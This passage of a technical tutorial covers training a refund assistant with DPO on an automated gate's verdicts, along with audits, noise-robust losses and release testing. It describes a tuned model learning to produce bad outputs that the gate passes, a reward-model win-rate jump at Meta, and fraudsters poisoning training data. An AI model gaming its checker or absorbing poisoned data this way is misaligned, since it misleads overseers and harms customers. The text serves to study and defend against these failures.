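Overall rates can hide a rule that always gets one kind of email wrong. The faulty delivery rule from earlier blocked all 400 correct refunds that included delivery and passed all 100 that wrongly left it out, without changing the totals in the log. About 40 of the 200 blocked orders in the audit would involve delivery, and all of them would be good. The Wilson interval for the share of good orders among them would have a lower end of 91%, so the shop could be confident that the rule was faulty. The passed sample would contain only two or three delivery orders, so the shop should draw more passed delivery orders before estimating how often the rule accepts a bad one.

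The Youden index summarizes the gate's accuracy for each kind of request. It is the pass rate for good orders minus the pass rate for bad ones, so it is 1 for a perfect gate and 0 for one whose verdicts are uninformative. The shop's gate scores 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 overall, but the delivery rule scores −1. According to one analysis in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the speed of online reinforcement learning is proportional to this index, and training makes the model worse when the index is negative.

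When a group is small, its true error rate can be higher than the rate reviewers observe. If they find no errors in 20 orders of one kind, the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

### Repairs in order of cost

#### Fixing or dropping a rule

The easiest repair is to correct a rule and rerun it on the stored orders. Small changes to a rule can greatly affect how many correct outputs it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in one configuration.

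If nobody can fix the rule, the shop can drop the pairs that depend on it. In the earlier table, the delivery rule reversed 20% of the pairs. Without the delivery emails, about 96% of the remaining pairs would be ranked correctly and 4% would contain two bad orders. The assistant would learn nothing about delivery charges, but that is better than learning to leave them out.

#### Rechecking only blocked outputs

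When a gate mostly errs by blocking good outputs, a second checker needs to review only the blocked ones. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this approach for mathematics. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, then collected 226,000 correctly formatted answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models reviewed each rejected answer, and the researchers counted it as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this test, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct.

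The most common cause of false blocks was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the recovered answers by hand and found one mistake. They didn't check a sample of the answers the two models still marked wrong, so the true share of false blocks may be higher.

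TinyV is a small language model that runs only after the rule-based checker rejects an answer. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 54.46% with these repairs and 51.82% without them.

The shop would have to recheck 2,000 orders instead of 10,000. Suppose the second checker recovers 90% of the good blocked orders and wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones. It would recover 360 good orders and 80 bad ones. The shop could then treat all 440 as passed or leave them out of training:

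| | Bad orders among passed | Good orders among blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No recheck | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Recovered orders count as passed | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Recovered orders left out | 5.0% | 2.6% |

Leaving them out is probably better for DPO, since the quality of the chosen responses seems to matter most. If the shop again draws passed and blocked orders independently, the share of pairs with two good orders falls from 19% to about 2%. This benefit depends on the second checker making different mistakes from the first. A model judge whose instructions contain the same wrong delivery policy would recover none of those orders.

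#### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger checker

Many model judges give a score as well as a verdict, so the shop can reserve its expensive checks for unclear cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy needs only two thresholds when the scores are accurate probabilities. The system accepts outputs that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a stronger checker.

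Suppose a human review costs the shop £2, a false pass costs £40 and a false block costs £10. If an order has probability $s$ of being good, accepting it without review has an expected cost of £40 × (1 − $s$), and rejecting it costs £10 × $s$. The shop should accept when $s$ is above 0.95, reject when $s$ is below 0.20, and pay for a review in between.

Real scores are rarely accurate probabilities, so the researchers also developed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as results come in. It sends a small random share of the confident cases to the stronger checker, because the judge's mistakes would go undetected if those cases always skipped review. It divides each update by the probability that the case was checked, as in inverse-propensity weighting.

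On small Sudoku puzzles, a system that sent every step to the stronger checker solved 44.2% of puzzles with an average of 5.32 strong checks each. The two-threshold algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, or 46% fewer. The weaker checker alone solved 33.6%. Savings were smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weaker checker's scores were less decisive. There, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while sending every step to the stronger checker reached 63.5% with 2.8.

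The algorithm controls error rates only on average over all cases. It could meet its target while getting every delivery email wrong, so the shop would still need to audit each kind of request separately.

#### Using a different checker for evaluation

If the same judge ranks the outputs in each pair and scores the tuned assistant, the score can rise because the assistant has learned that judge's preferences. For example, Xia and colleagues tested a correction method for IPO on a summarisation task, using trusted labels from Claude Haiku 5.5. The method raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% when Haiku also judged the results. When the judge was a GPT model that had no part in training, the win rate went from 67.7% to 67.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

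Another company's model may not be an independent judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. The shop would do better to evaluate with human reviewers, or with calculations that don't use the gate's code. It has to pay for and maintain this second checker, but without one it can't tell whether the assistant has improved or has only learned to satisfy the gate.

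### Building pairs from two scores

If the gate has several checks, the shop must also decide how to combine them when it builds pairs. Cieślak and Łubiński show how much this choice can matter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model proposed engine designs, which had to be feasible and close to a target mass. The researchers built two datasets of 4,000 pairs each from the same pool of designs and the same scores. One dataset treated feasibility as a hard requirement, and the other added the feasibility and mass scores together. The DPO training was otherwise the same.

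The model trained with the hard requirement met both goals in 31.1% of its designs, compared with 13.4% for the model trained on summed scores. When the same selector picked the best of 16 designs from each model, the rates were 75.8% and 59.6%. In the summed-score pairs, the chosen and rejected designs differed a lot in feasibility but hardly at all in how close they were to the target mass, so the model could learn little about mass from them.

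Adding the scores with a weight of 0.1 on feasibility did just as well as the hard requirement (0.312), even though only 15% of the pairs it produced were the same. On a set of arithmetic word problems, the choice of method made almost no difference. The shop can check its own data by counting how many pairs differ in the amount, how many in the reason and how many in both. If nearly every pair differs only in the amount, training will do little to improve the reasons.

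### Losses that allow for reversed pairs

After these repairs, some pairs will still be in the wrong order. Two versions of the DPO loss allow for this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of reversed pairs, $\ell$ the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as recorded, and $\ell'$ the loss with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The label-smoothed loss, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smoothed}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,\ell'$$

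Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced the noise-corrected loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For the kettle pair partway through training, $\ell$ is 0.513 and $\ell'$ is 0.913. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the smoothed loss is 0.553 and the corrected loss is 0.463. If the same pair had entered the data in reverse, its corrected loss would be 0.963. The average of the two corrected losses, weighted by the probability of each order, is 0.9 × 0.463 + 0.1 × 0.963 = 0.513, which is the ordinary loss on the correctly ordered pair. This holds for any pair because, in the weighted average, the reversed loss cancels out of the numerator and the correct loss has coefficient $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, which cancels the denominator.

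The smoothed loss doesn't have this property, but it limits how far training separates the two log-ratios. It is lowest when the model gives the recorded order a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 between the log-ratios when $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and β = 0.1. The corrected loss has no minimum and keeps falling, eventually below zero, as the gap grows. If the model can memorise its pairs, the gap will therefore keep widening for as long as training continues.

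Neither loss would help the shop much. Of its pairs, 76% are ranked correctly and 1% are reversed, so only 1.3% of the pairs with a true difference are wrong. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.013, the corrected loss for the kettle pair is 0.508 instead of 0.513. The 23% of pairs with no true difference are a much larger problem, and neither loss fixes it, because swapping two equally good outputs still leaves one marked as better.

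Both losses also assume that reversals are random. With the faulty delivery rule, about 21% of pairs with a true difference are reversed, including every delivery pair. A single $\varepsilon$ of 0.21 would treat each delivery pair as 79% likely to be right, so training would still teach the assistant to leave out delivery charges.

### Weights for individual pairs

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO, October 2026) replaces the single error rate with a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each pair. If the model gives the recorded order a probability of $p_i$, the method models the chance of seeing that label as

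$$w_i\,p_i + (1-w_i)(1-p_i)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses its preference label. After a short period of ordinary DPO, training alternates between updating the pair weights and updating the model. A penalty keeps a pair's weight at exactly 1 unless the model's ranking of the pair clearly contradicts the label.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing some of them at random. The table gives win rates against a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so 50% means equally good. Pair accuracy is the share of held-out pairs with clean labels that the model ranked correctly. The label-smoothed and noise-corrected losses had an advantage because they used the true share of reversals. PLC-DPO is another method that adjusts each pair separately.

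| Method | Win rate, 10% reversed | Win rate, 30% reversed | Pair accuracy, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 43.9% | 29.9% | 66.9% |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 49.4% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 55.1% | 61.2% |

Pair accuracy did not track the quality of the outputs. Label smoothing had the best accuracy and the worst win rate, while the two methods with the highest win rates had the lowest accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation. The shop should compare outputs when choosing $\varepsilon$, because relying on held-out pair accuracy could leave it with the worst assistant.

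The weights are also a poor substitute for an audit. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the reversed pairs and 11–13% of the correct ones. When 10% of pairs were reversed, only 24% of the flags were right. Some of this error is unavoidable. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, a pair is as likely to be reversed as not, and the true difference in reward is $d$. With only one label, even someone who knew the model's ideal weights would misclassify that pair with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 40% for a difference of 0.4 and 5% for a difference of 3.

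Consistent gate errors are even harder to correct. If every delivery pair is reversed, the model may learn the wrong rule during the initial DPO stage. Its predictions would then match the bad labels, so the labels' weights would stay at 1. In a simulation that tied 40% reversals to a feature of the data, no method recovered the right preference.

A simpler option is to give uncertain pairs less weight. Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) do this in *TUR-DPO* for answers that involve reasoning. They break each response into claims several times and reduce the pair's weight when the results vary. They also warn that the weights can introduce bias, because hard inputs tend to produce both uncertain pairs and wrong labels. They set a minimum weight to limit this bias. For the shop, giving uncertain pairs less weight would also shift training towards easy emails, where the assistant needs the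 least help.

### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues' Debiased DPO (DB-DPO) instead estimates the effect of the gate's errors on the loss and subtracts it. It needs a large set of $N$ pairs labeled by an automatic judge and a smaller set of $n$ pairs labeled by both the judge and people.

Write $\hat z$ for the automatic label on a pair and $z$ for the human label. The shop wants to minimise the average of $\ell(z)$, but for most pairs it can only calculate $\ell(\hat z)$. The error in the average loss is

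$$B = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z)\bigr]$$

Subtracting $B$ from the average of $\ell(\hat z)$ leaves the average of $\ell(z)$, whatever pattern the errors follow. The pairs with both labels provide an estimate of $B$, so the debiased loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DB}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\hat z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\bigl[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\bigr]$$

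The ratio $r_i$ corrects for differences between the responses in the two sets. It is the probability of the pair's responses under the model that generated the large set, divided by their probability under the model that generated the small set. If the shop draws the human-labelled pairs at random from its finished pairs, every $r_i$ is 1.

The term in brackets is zero when the two labels agree and simplifies to $-\beta h_i$ when they disagree, where $h_i$ is the gap between the two log-ratios in the direction of the automatic label. So only pairs with conflicting labels contribute to the correction, and each one pushes the model away from the automatic judge's choice.

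#### A worked case

Suppose the shop has 1,000 pairs in which both refund orders are good and one is longer than the other. The gate favours length, so the longer order is the chosen response in 900 pairs. Reviewers compare the orders in 100 of these pairs. They have no reason to prefer either one and choose the longer order 50 times, whereas the gate chose it in 90 of the same 100 pairs.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the model can learn only one number, $t$, which is β times the gap in favour of the longer order. Let $L(t) = -\log\sigma(t)$. The average loss with the gate's labels is

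$$0.9\,L(t) + 0.1\,L(-t)$$

This is lowest when σ($t$) = 0.9, or $t$ ≈ 2.2, which is a strong preference for long orders. The estimated error in the loss is

$$\bigl[0.9\,L(t) + 0.1\,L(-t)\bigr] - \bigl[0.5\,L(t) + 0.5\,L(-t)\bigr]$$

After subtraction, the loss is $0.5\,L(t) + 0.5\,L(-t)$, which is lowest at $t = 0$, so the preference for length is gone. Samples won't usually match this well. If the gate had chosen the longer order in 86 of the 100 pairs, the coefficients would be 0.54 and 0.46, and the best $t$ would be 0.16, which is still much closer to zero than 2.2.

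Unlike the noise-corrected losses, the method can deal with a consistent bias among pairs that have no true difference. But a real language model has billions of weights and could learn to reverse the few disputed pairs without unlearning its general preference for length. Because a disputed pair's contribution to the loss has no lower limit, doing so would keep lowering the loss indefinitely. The paper's proofs avoid this problem by assuming that rewards are bounded. The shop should hold back some of the human-labelled pairs and stop training when the loss on them begins to rise.

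#### Results with biased judges

Xia and colleagues tested the method with automatic judges deliberately biased towards the first response listed, longer summaries, or text to which the judge itself assigned high probability. These judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63–67% of the time. By default, 20% of the pairs had trusted labels. They also trained a model with ordinary DPO on the same mixture of trusted and biased labels.

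| Task and measure | DPO, mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO, all trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, average positive sentiment | 92.6% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| Summaries, win rate | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, win rate | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO closed about 60% of the gap to fully trusted labels for film reviews, 28% for summaries and 35% for dialogue. The dialogue result is uncertain, with a margin of error of 1.9 points on each figure. The margins of error also exclude variation between training runs.

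More trusted labels generally helped. On summaries, DB-DPO reached 69.5% with trusted labels on 5% of the pairs, 73.4% with 10% and 76.3% with 30%. Ordinary DPO reached 67.1%, 67.9% and 72.5% at the same shares. The pool had 14,764 prompts, so even 5% meant about 740 labels. Setting the density ratio to 1 lowered the summary result only slightly, from 74.6% to 74.0%.

The trusted labels in these experiments came from a sentiment model for the film reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks, with none from people. The experiments therefore show that the method can move a model towards a chosen source of labels, but not how well it works with human reviewers, who are inconsistent.

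#### What the method assumes

Both sets of pairs must have the same distribution of inputs. If the shop sends only suspicious emails to its reviewers, the estimated error will apply only to those emails. The density ratio doesn't correct this, because it compares different responses for the same input.

Any response that can appear in the large set must also have some chance of appearing in the human-labelled set. For example, human-labelled comparisons from an old version of the assistant that never offered partial refunds would give no information about how the gate ranks responses that offer them.

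The method treats human labels as correct, so if reviewers also prefer longer orders, the correction will leave that preference in place. The method needs fewer human labels when the gate and the reviewers mostly agree, because there is less error to estimate.

This method needs labels on pairs, but reviewers in the audit described earlier judge single orders. The shop would have to draw several hundred finished pairs at random and ask people to compare the two orders in each, without telling them which is the chosen response.

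### Audits after the assistant improves

An audit measures the gate's performance on one version of the assistant. Suppose that 1,600 of the shop's 2,000 bad orders have the wrong amount and 400 have the wrong reason. The gate blocks every wrong amount and passes every wrong reason, so it passes 20% of bad orders. After training, the assistant makes only 100 mistakes with amounts in the next 10,000 orders but still gives 400 wrong reasons. The same gate now passes 400 of 500 bad orders, or 80%. Gupta and Joshi report a similar effect with a real checker, which rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

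Cieślak and Łubiński argue that this can lead a team to replace a checker that works. They consider a checker for one requirement, such as the right amount, that a team tests by how well its scores predict whether the whole output is good. Their measure is the AUC, the chance that the checker scores a random good output above a random bad one. It splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

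Here $q$ is the share of bad outputs that already meet the checker's requirement. $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the checker separates good outputs from those that fail its requirement, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ measures how well it separates good outputs from bad ones that meet it. A perfect check of the refund amount has $A_{\text{own}}$ = 1 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ = 0.5, because it can't detect a wrong reason. Its AUC is therefore $1 - q/2$. In the shop, $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after training, so the check's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

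The overall AUC can even rise when a checker gets worse at its own task. In a test on Reddit comments, a good output had to show neither annoyance nor gratitude. A classifier for annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 at detecting annoyance but 0.442 against the combined target. Mixing in scores for gratitude lowered its AUC for annoyance to 0.570 and raised its AUC against the combined target to 0.681. Cieślak and Łubiński chose this pair of emotions after trying several, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

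Retraining the checker in response to a low AUC can make it worse. In one test, checkers screened programs that process heart signals on small devices and had to detect those that exceeded limits on time or memory. The original checkers did this perfectly. After retraining on new outputs labeled for overall success, their AUC for detecting these violations fell by 0.09–0.12 for neural networks and by 0.43–0.48 for tree-based models. When the retrained checkers screened programs, the share of selected programs that broke the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points.

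Even with correct labels for the limits, the AUC still fell by 0.235 in one of the four settings, because the improved model's outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding outputs from the original model, with labels for the limits, kept the AUC at 1.000 in every setting. The experiment used small checkers with a precise requirement, and nobody has yet repeated it with a large language model as the judge.

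The shop can fix this by judging the amount and the reason separately in every audit and by keeping bad orders from earlier versions of the assistant. If only 5% of the remaining bad orders had wrong amounts, reviewers would have to find about 1,000 bad orders to collect 50 with wrong amounts. The old log already contains 1,600. The shop should report results on the old and new orders separately, because the few wrong amounts the new assistant still produces may be harder to detect.

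## Testing the tuned model and repeating the cycle

Suppose the shop trains its assistant on the repaired pairs and runs it on 10,000 new emails. The gate now passes 8,800 orders (88%), up from 8,000 (80%). The rise could have two very different explanations.

The assistant may have improved. If the gate still passes 95% of good orders and 20% of bad ones, the share of good orders $g$ satisfies

$$0.95g + 0.20(1-g) = 0.88$$

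which gives about 90.7%. Or the assistant may be no better, with 80% of its orders still good, and have learned to write bad orders that the gate accepts. The false-pass rate $f$ then satisfies

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.20f = 0.88$$

which gives 60%, three times the old rate.

| Per 10,000 emails | Before training | Better orders | Same quality, more false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that are good | 80% | 90.7% | 80% |
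| Good orders passed | 7,600 | 8,613 | 7,600 |
| Bad orders passed | 400 | 187 | 1,200 |
| Good orders blocked | 400 | 453 | 400 |
| Bad orders blocked | 1,600 | 747 | 800 |
| Pass rate | 80% | 88% | 88% |

The log would contain 8,800 passes and 1,200 blocks whether the number of wrong refunds reaching customers fell by more than half or tripled. The actual change could also be somewhere in between. If the assistant has learned the format that the gate tends to pass, some of the rise in passes might come from good orders that the gate used to block.

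To find out, people have to judge some of the new orders. Among 200 passed orders drawn at random, they would find about four bad ones if the assistant had improved and 27 if it hadn't. The 95% ranges for those results don't overlap (0.8–5.0% and 9.4–18.9%), so even this small sample would settle the question. Judging only blocked orders would hardly help, because the share of good ones would be similar in both cases (38% and 33%). Labels from the earlier audit don't help either, since they describe the old assistant's orders.

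### Tests that reuse the gate's decisions

AgentTune automates retraining and release. It collects failed runs, has a language model write a corrected response to each, and retrains when any one of six conditions holds:

- The number of stored failures reaches a limit.
- One cause accounts for too large a share of them.
- There are enough corrected examples.
- The average reward drifts below its baseline.
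- A new kind of failure keeps recurring.
- Too much time has passed since the last round.

The library doesn't start a second training round while one is running, or train on a buffer of mostly bad examples. These are sensible rules for deciding when to train, but they don't detect false passes. By default, the reward is the verdict, so a bad output that passes gets full reward.

Before release, AgentTune compares the old and new models on cases rebuilt from past successful runs. It also checks separately for a decline in how the model works through its steps. If the new model passes both checks, AgentTune deploys it automatically and keeps a backup of the old one for rollback. Lyngkhoi and colleagues point out that no person has to approve the new model.

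One demonstration of the cycle used a bank's identity-check workflow that kept repeating the same steps. After a round of DPO, the model answered all six held-out cases correctly, up from two. The check on the model's steps did not run, so the release depended on accuracy alone, even though the original fault was repeating steps.

This test shows that the software works end to end and that the new model can handle a few cases the system has handled before, but it is weak evidence of improvement. Four cases changed and all four got better, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. Two pilots by Sarkar show how unreliable such small tests can be. Both used the same code, seed and eight test tasks, but the untuned model correctly escalated 100% of the tasks that needed a human in the first pilot and 50% in the second. DPO then appeared to halve that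 rate in the first pilot and double it in the second. Only about a quarter of the tasks called for escalation, so a single task could account for the difference.

More cases would fix the noise but leave two other problems. Inputs on which every past run failed can't appear in a test built from successes. The answer key also contains the system's mistakes. Under the shop's faulty delivery rule, a £60 refund for a £60 lamp with £5 delivery would count as a past success, so a new assistant that correctly refunded £65 would fail the test.

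Verma's schedule for training a web agent has a similar weakness at the DPO stage. The project moves on when the guardrail's pass rate is higher than before DPO, but the same guardrail labelled the pairs, so a rise could mean better actions or more false passes. A flat pass rate would still be useful to know about, because it could mean that the pairs or the training code are broken.

Later stages of Verma's process also measure task success in a sandboxed copy of the website and then run a held-out evaluation of safety and success. Verma's general rules for releasing a model require at least 500 test samples, the same scoring script for the old and new models, and thresholds chosen before training.

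### A better release test

The shop can compare the old and new assistants offline, with payments disconnected, on four sets of emails:

| Test | Emails | The new assistant should |
|---|---|---|
| Recent emails | 500 drawn at random from the weeks after the training data ends | Write more good orders |
| Known gate errors | Those behind every false pass and false block found in audits | Repeat fewer bad orders and still write the correct ones that the gate blocked |
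| Work outside the gate's rules | 200 about replacements, missing details or complaints | Do no worse |
| Blind comparison | 200 for which both versions wrote good orders | Win at least about half |

Reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote an order or what the gate decided. The first test gives the most direct estimate of quality. If about 80% of each version's orders are good, a test on 500 emails has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points on the difference, so it could detect a rise to 90.7% but not to 82%. Verma describes a ranking of models that changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

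The earlier audit found 10 false passes and 40 false blocks, which is enough to start the second set. The shop must keep these emails out of training, or the assistant could memorise the answers. For the blind comparison, reviewers see the two orders in a random sequence. The comparison can reveal changes that the gate doesn't check for, such as longer reasons or a colder tone.

If the new assistant does well, the shop can give it to a random 5% of customers and keep the rest on the old one. Assigning whole customers prevents one person from getting two different answers about the same kettle. In a trial of 500 emails, the gate would pass about 440 orders, and about 9 of them would be bad if the good explanation is right, or about 60 if the bad one is. Reviewers should judge a random sample of these orders right away, because customer disputes take weeks to arrive and people rarely complain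 about refunds that are too large.

The shop should decide in advance what result would end the trial. It also needs to keep the old model with its prompt template and settings, and practise switching back to it. Verma warns that a model can do well in training and then produce tool calls that the production server can't read, so someone should send a real request through the whole system first. Switching back won't recover refunds already paid, which is a good reason to set a low refund limit during the trial.

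The gate has to stay in place even if the new assistant passes every test. Even when 90.7% of its orders are good, the assistant writes 933 bad ones per 10,000 emails, and the gate stops 747 of them. Without the gate, all 933 would reach customers, more than twice as many as reached them before training.

### What changes after several rounds

The new assistant's log is a poorer source of pairs than the old one's. As the assistant improves, the gate blocks fewer orders, and a larger share of the blocked orders are good. The table assumes that the gate's error rates stay the same and that the shop draws passed and blocked orders independently.

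| Good orders | Blocked per 10,000 | Good orders among blocked | Pairs with two good orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 20% | 19% |
| 90.7% | 1,200 | 38% | 37% |
| 95% | 875 | 54% | 54% |
| 99% | 575 | 86% | 86% |

Once the assistant is right 95% of the time, more than half of its new pairs contain no real difference in quality, so training on them can only teach it the gate's biases, such as favoring long reasons.

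Those preferences can also build up from round to round. Suppose the shop starts each round from the latest model and uses it as the new reference. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches the exact solution given earlier, then after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Five rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by five, so the penalty for moving away from the original model becomes much weaker. For example, suppose the gate's errors give long reasons an extra reward of 0.05, β is 0.1, and the assistant writes long reasons half the time. Each round multiplies the odds of a long reason by about 1.65. The share rises to 62% after one round and 92% after five.

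Real training rarely reaches the exact solution, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. The shop can limit the effect by starting each round from the original model and training on data from all rounds together. The penalty then always measures distance from the original model.

#### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove where a simpler version of this cycle ends. Their model is a linear regression, which estimates a set of unknown coefficients $\theta^\star$ from real data. It then generates new data points, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model fits its coefficients again using only the accepted points. The verifier accepts points that are close enough to the predictions of its own coefficients, $\theta_c$. Let $D_k$ be the average squared distance between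 the model's estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds. Then

$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + \sigma^2 p \sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{\rho^{2m-1}}{n_{k-m}}$$

Here $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $p$ is the number of coefficients, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $n_i$ is the number of accepted points per direction in round $i$. The first term shrinks with every round, and the second approaches zero if $n_i$ grows without limit.

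The true coefficients don't appear in the bound. The model moves towards the verifier's estimate of them, so it reaches the true values only if that estimate is correct. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same values. Early rounds can still help a lot, because filtering removes random error before the verifier's bias becomes the main source of error.

The earlier rule that accepted refunds from the correct amount up to £5 above it shows what this could look like. For the £40 kettle, the middle of the accepted range is £42.50. Suppose the assistant's average refund starts at £35 and each round closes a fifth of the gap to £42.50. Ignoring noise, the average is £40.04 after five rounds, almost exactly the correct refund, and £41.69 after ten. A shop that tested only the first five rounds would expect the sixth to help, but it would move the average further from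 £40.

The theorem assumes that the truth lies within the verifier's range of plausible values, that a linear model describes the data correctly, and that the generated inputs follow a particular design. The proof covers training on accepted outputs only, so it doesn't apply to DPO. The process it analyzes also gets no information from outside the gate after the first round, whereas human corrections would add some.

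Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in two experiments with other models. An image model that started with 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of filtering and came close to one trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got worse. The verifier also tended to reject digits that were harder to generate, which reduced variety. In the other experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries and was retrained on the best 12.5% each round. Its scores rose and then levelled off, but the filter compared every summary with a human-written one, so it had much better information than the shop's gate.

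Selecting all the data with one reward is known to risk a loss of variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting rewards, and argues that mixing in real data helps but doesn't fully restore diversity. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites work showing that retraining on a mixture of real and generated data can be stable, and other work where feedback from deployment amplified a preference bias. Of the four retraining regimes in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025), two are stable under bounded reward errors and two are not.

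### Poisoned inputs

Repeated training also gives outsiders more chances to influence the assistant. Suppose fraudsters send hundreds of emails that say "photo attached" without attaching a photo. The assistant sometimes issues a full refund and sometimes asks for the photo. The gate has no access to attachments, so it passes the refunds, and it blocks the requests for a photo because they contain no refund amount. Every resulting pair trains the assistant to issue a refund when an email says "photo attached".

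The fraudsters don't need access to the training system, and a cap on pairs per customer won't stop them if they use many accounts. If the shop also builds its release test from past successes, the fraudsters' emails can end up in the test too. Lyngkhoi and colleagues warn of this risk in AgentTune's deployment check.

The shop can make such an attack harder by leaving new accounts out of training until their first refunds have gone undisputed for a few months. It can also search for groups of emails with unusually similar wording and have a person read them. Reviewers of the release test should see the full case, including attachments, so they can catch problems the gate can't. A person should also approve each new version before customers use it.

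### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat models

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Meta built 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and April 2025. In each round, Meta collected recent conversations, asked trained annotators to compare replies, and trained reward models on the annotators' choices. It then trained the chat model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

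Before the public launch in July 2024, Meta relied mainly on side-by-side human comparisons. Annotators chatted with two versions at once, and the system picked one of the two replies at random to continue the conversation, so that the history didn't favour either version. After launch, Meta tested eight new versions in randomised seven-day trials, typically with 10% of traffic for the new model and 10% for the current one. It measured how regularly people engaged (breadth) and how much active users engaged (depth). Seven of the eight improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

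Version 12 was the exception, and its results closely resemble the shop's misleading pass rate. On user conversations, the reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Its win rate on internal conversations was only 43.7%, which could have served as a warning. Meta now tries to keep win rates below 65%. Other teams shouldn't copy that number, because it comes largely from one failure, but a sudden jump in the win rate given by the model used for training is a good reason to investigate.

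The report also shows how quickly a reward model can go out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly ranked 72.5% of test pairs from that month's batch but only 56–58% of pairs from the next three batches. Adding new human labels brought accuracy on each new batch back to 72–74%. Reinforcement learning on conversations from the latest model also produced 10.6% more depth than training on older conversations.

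The model got worse at some things Meta wasn't trying to improve. The Llama model Meta started from had scored 86.0% on a programming test and 68.0% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while version 7 scored 66.6% and 50.5%. A refund assistant could lose abilities in the same way, so the release test needs tasks outside the gate's rules.

DPO played a small role. Nie and colleagues used it on a limited set of pairs to patch urgent safety and style problems. For example, the model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. Meta built fine-tuning and DPO data from these failures and corrected the reward model's bias towards English, and the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. For the main improvements, Meta first used an online version of DPO, then switched to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses the scores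 of all the replies sampled for a prompt. In a direct comparison of the two, GRPO increased breadth by 1.52%.

This is good evidence that a company can repeat the cycle many times and recover from a bad round. But Meta paid for new human judgments throughout, so the result doesn't show that a gate's verdicts alone are enough. Higher engagement also doesn't always mean higher quality. People may spend longer with a chatbot that flatters them, and a refund assistant that keeps customers talking is probably doing its job badly.

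### Feedback loops under the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such loops with suitable safeguards. The Act doesn't specify whether retraining in separate, scheduled rounds counts as continuing to learn.

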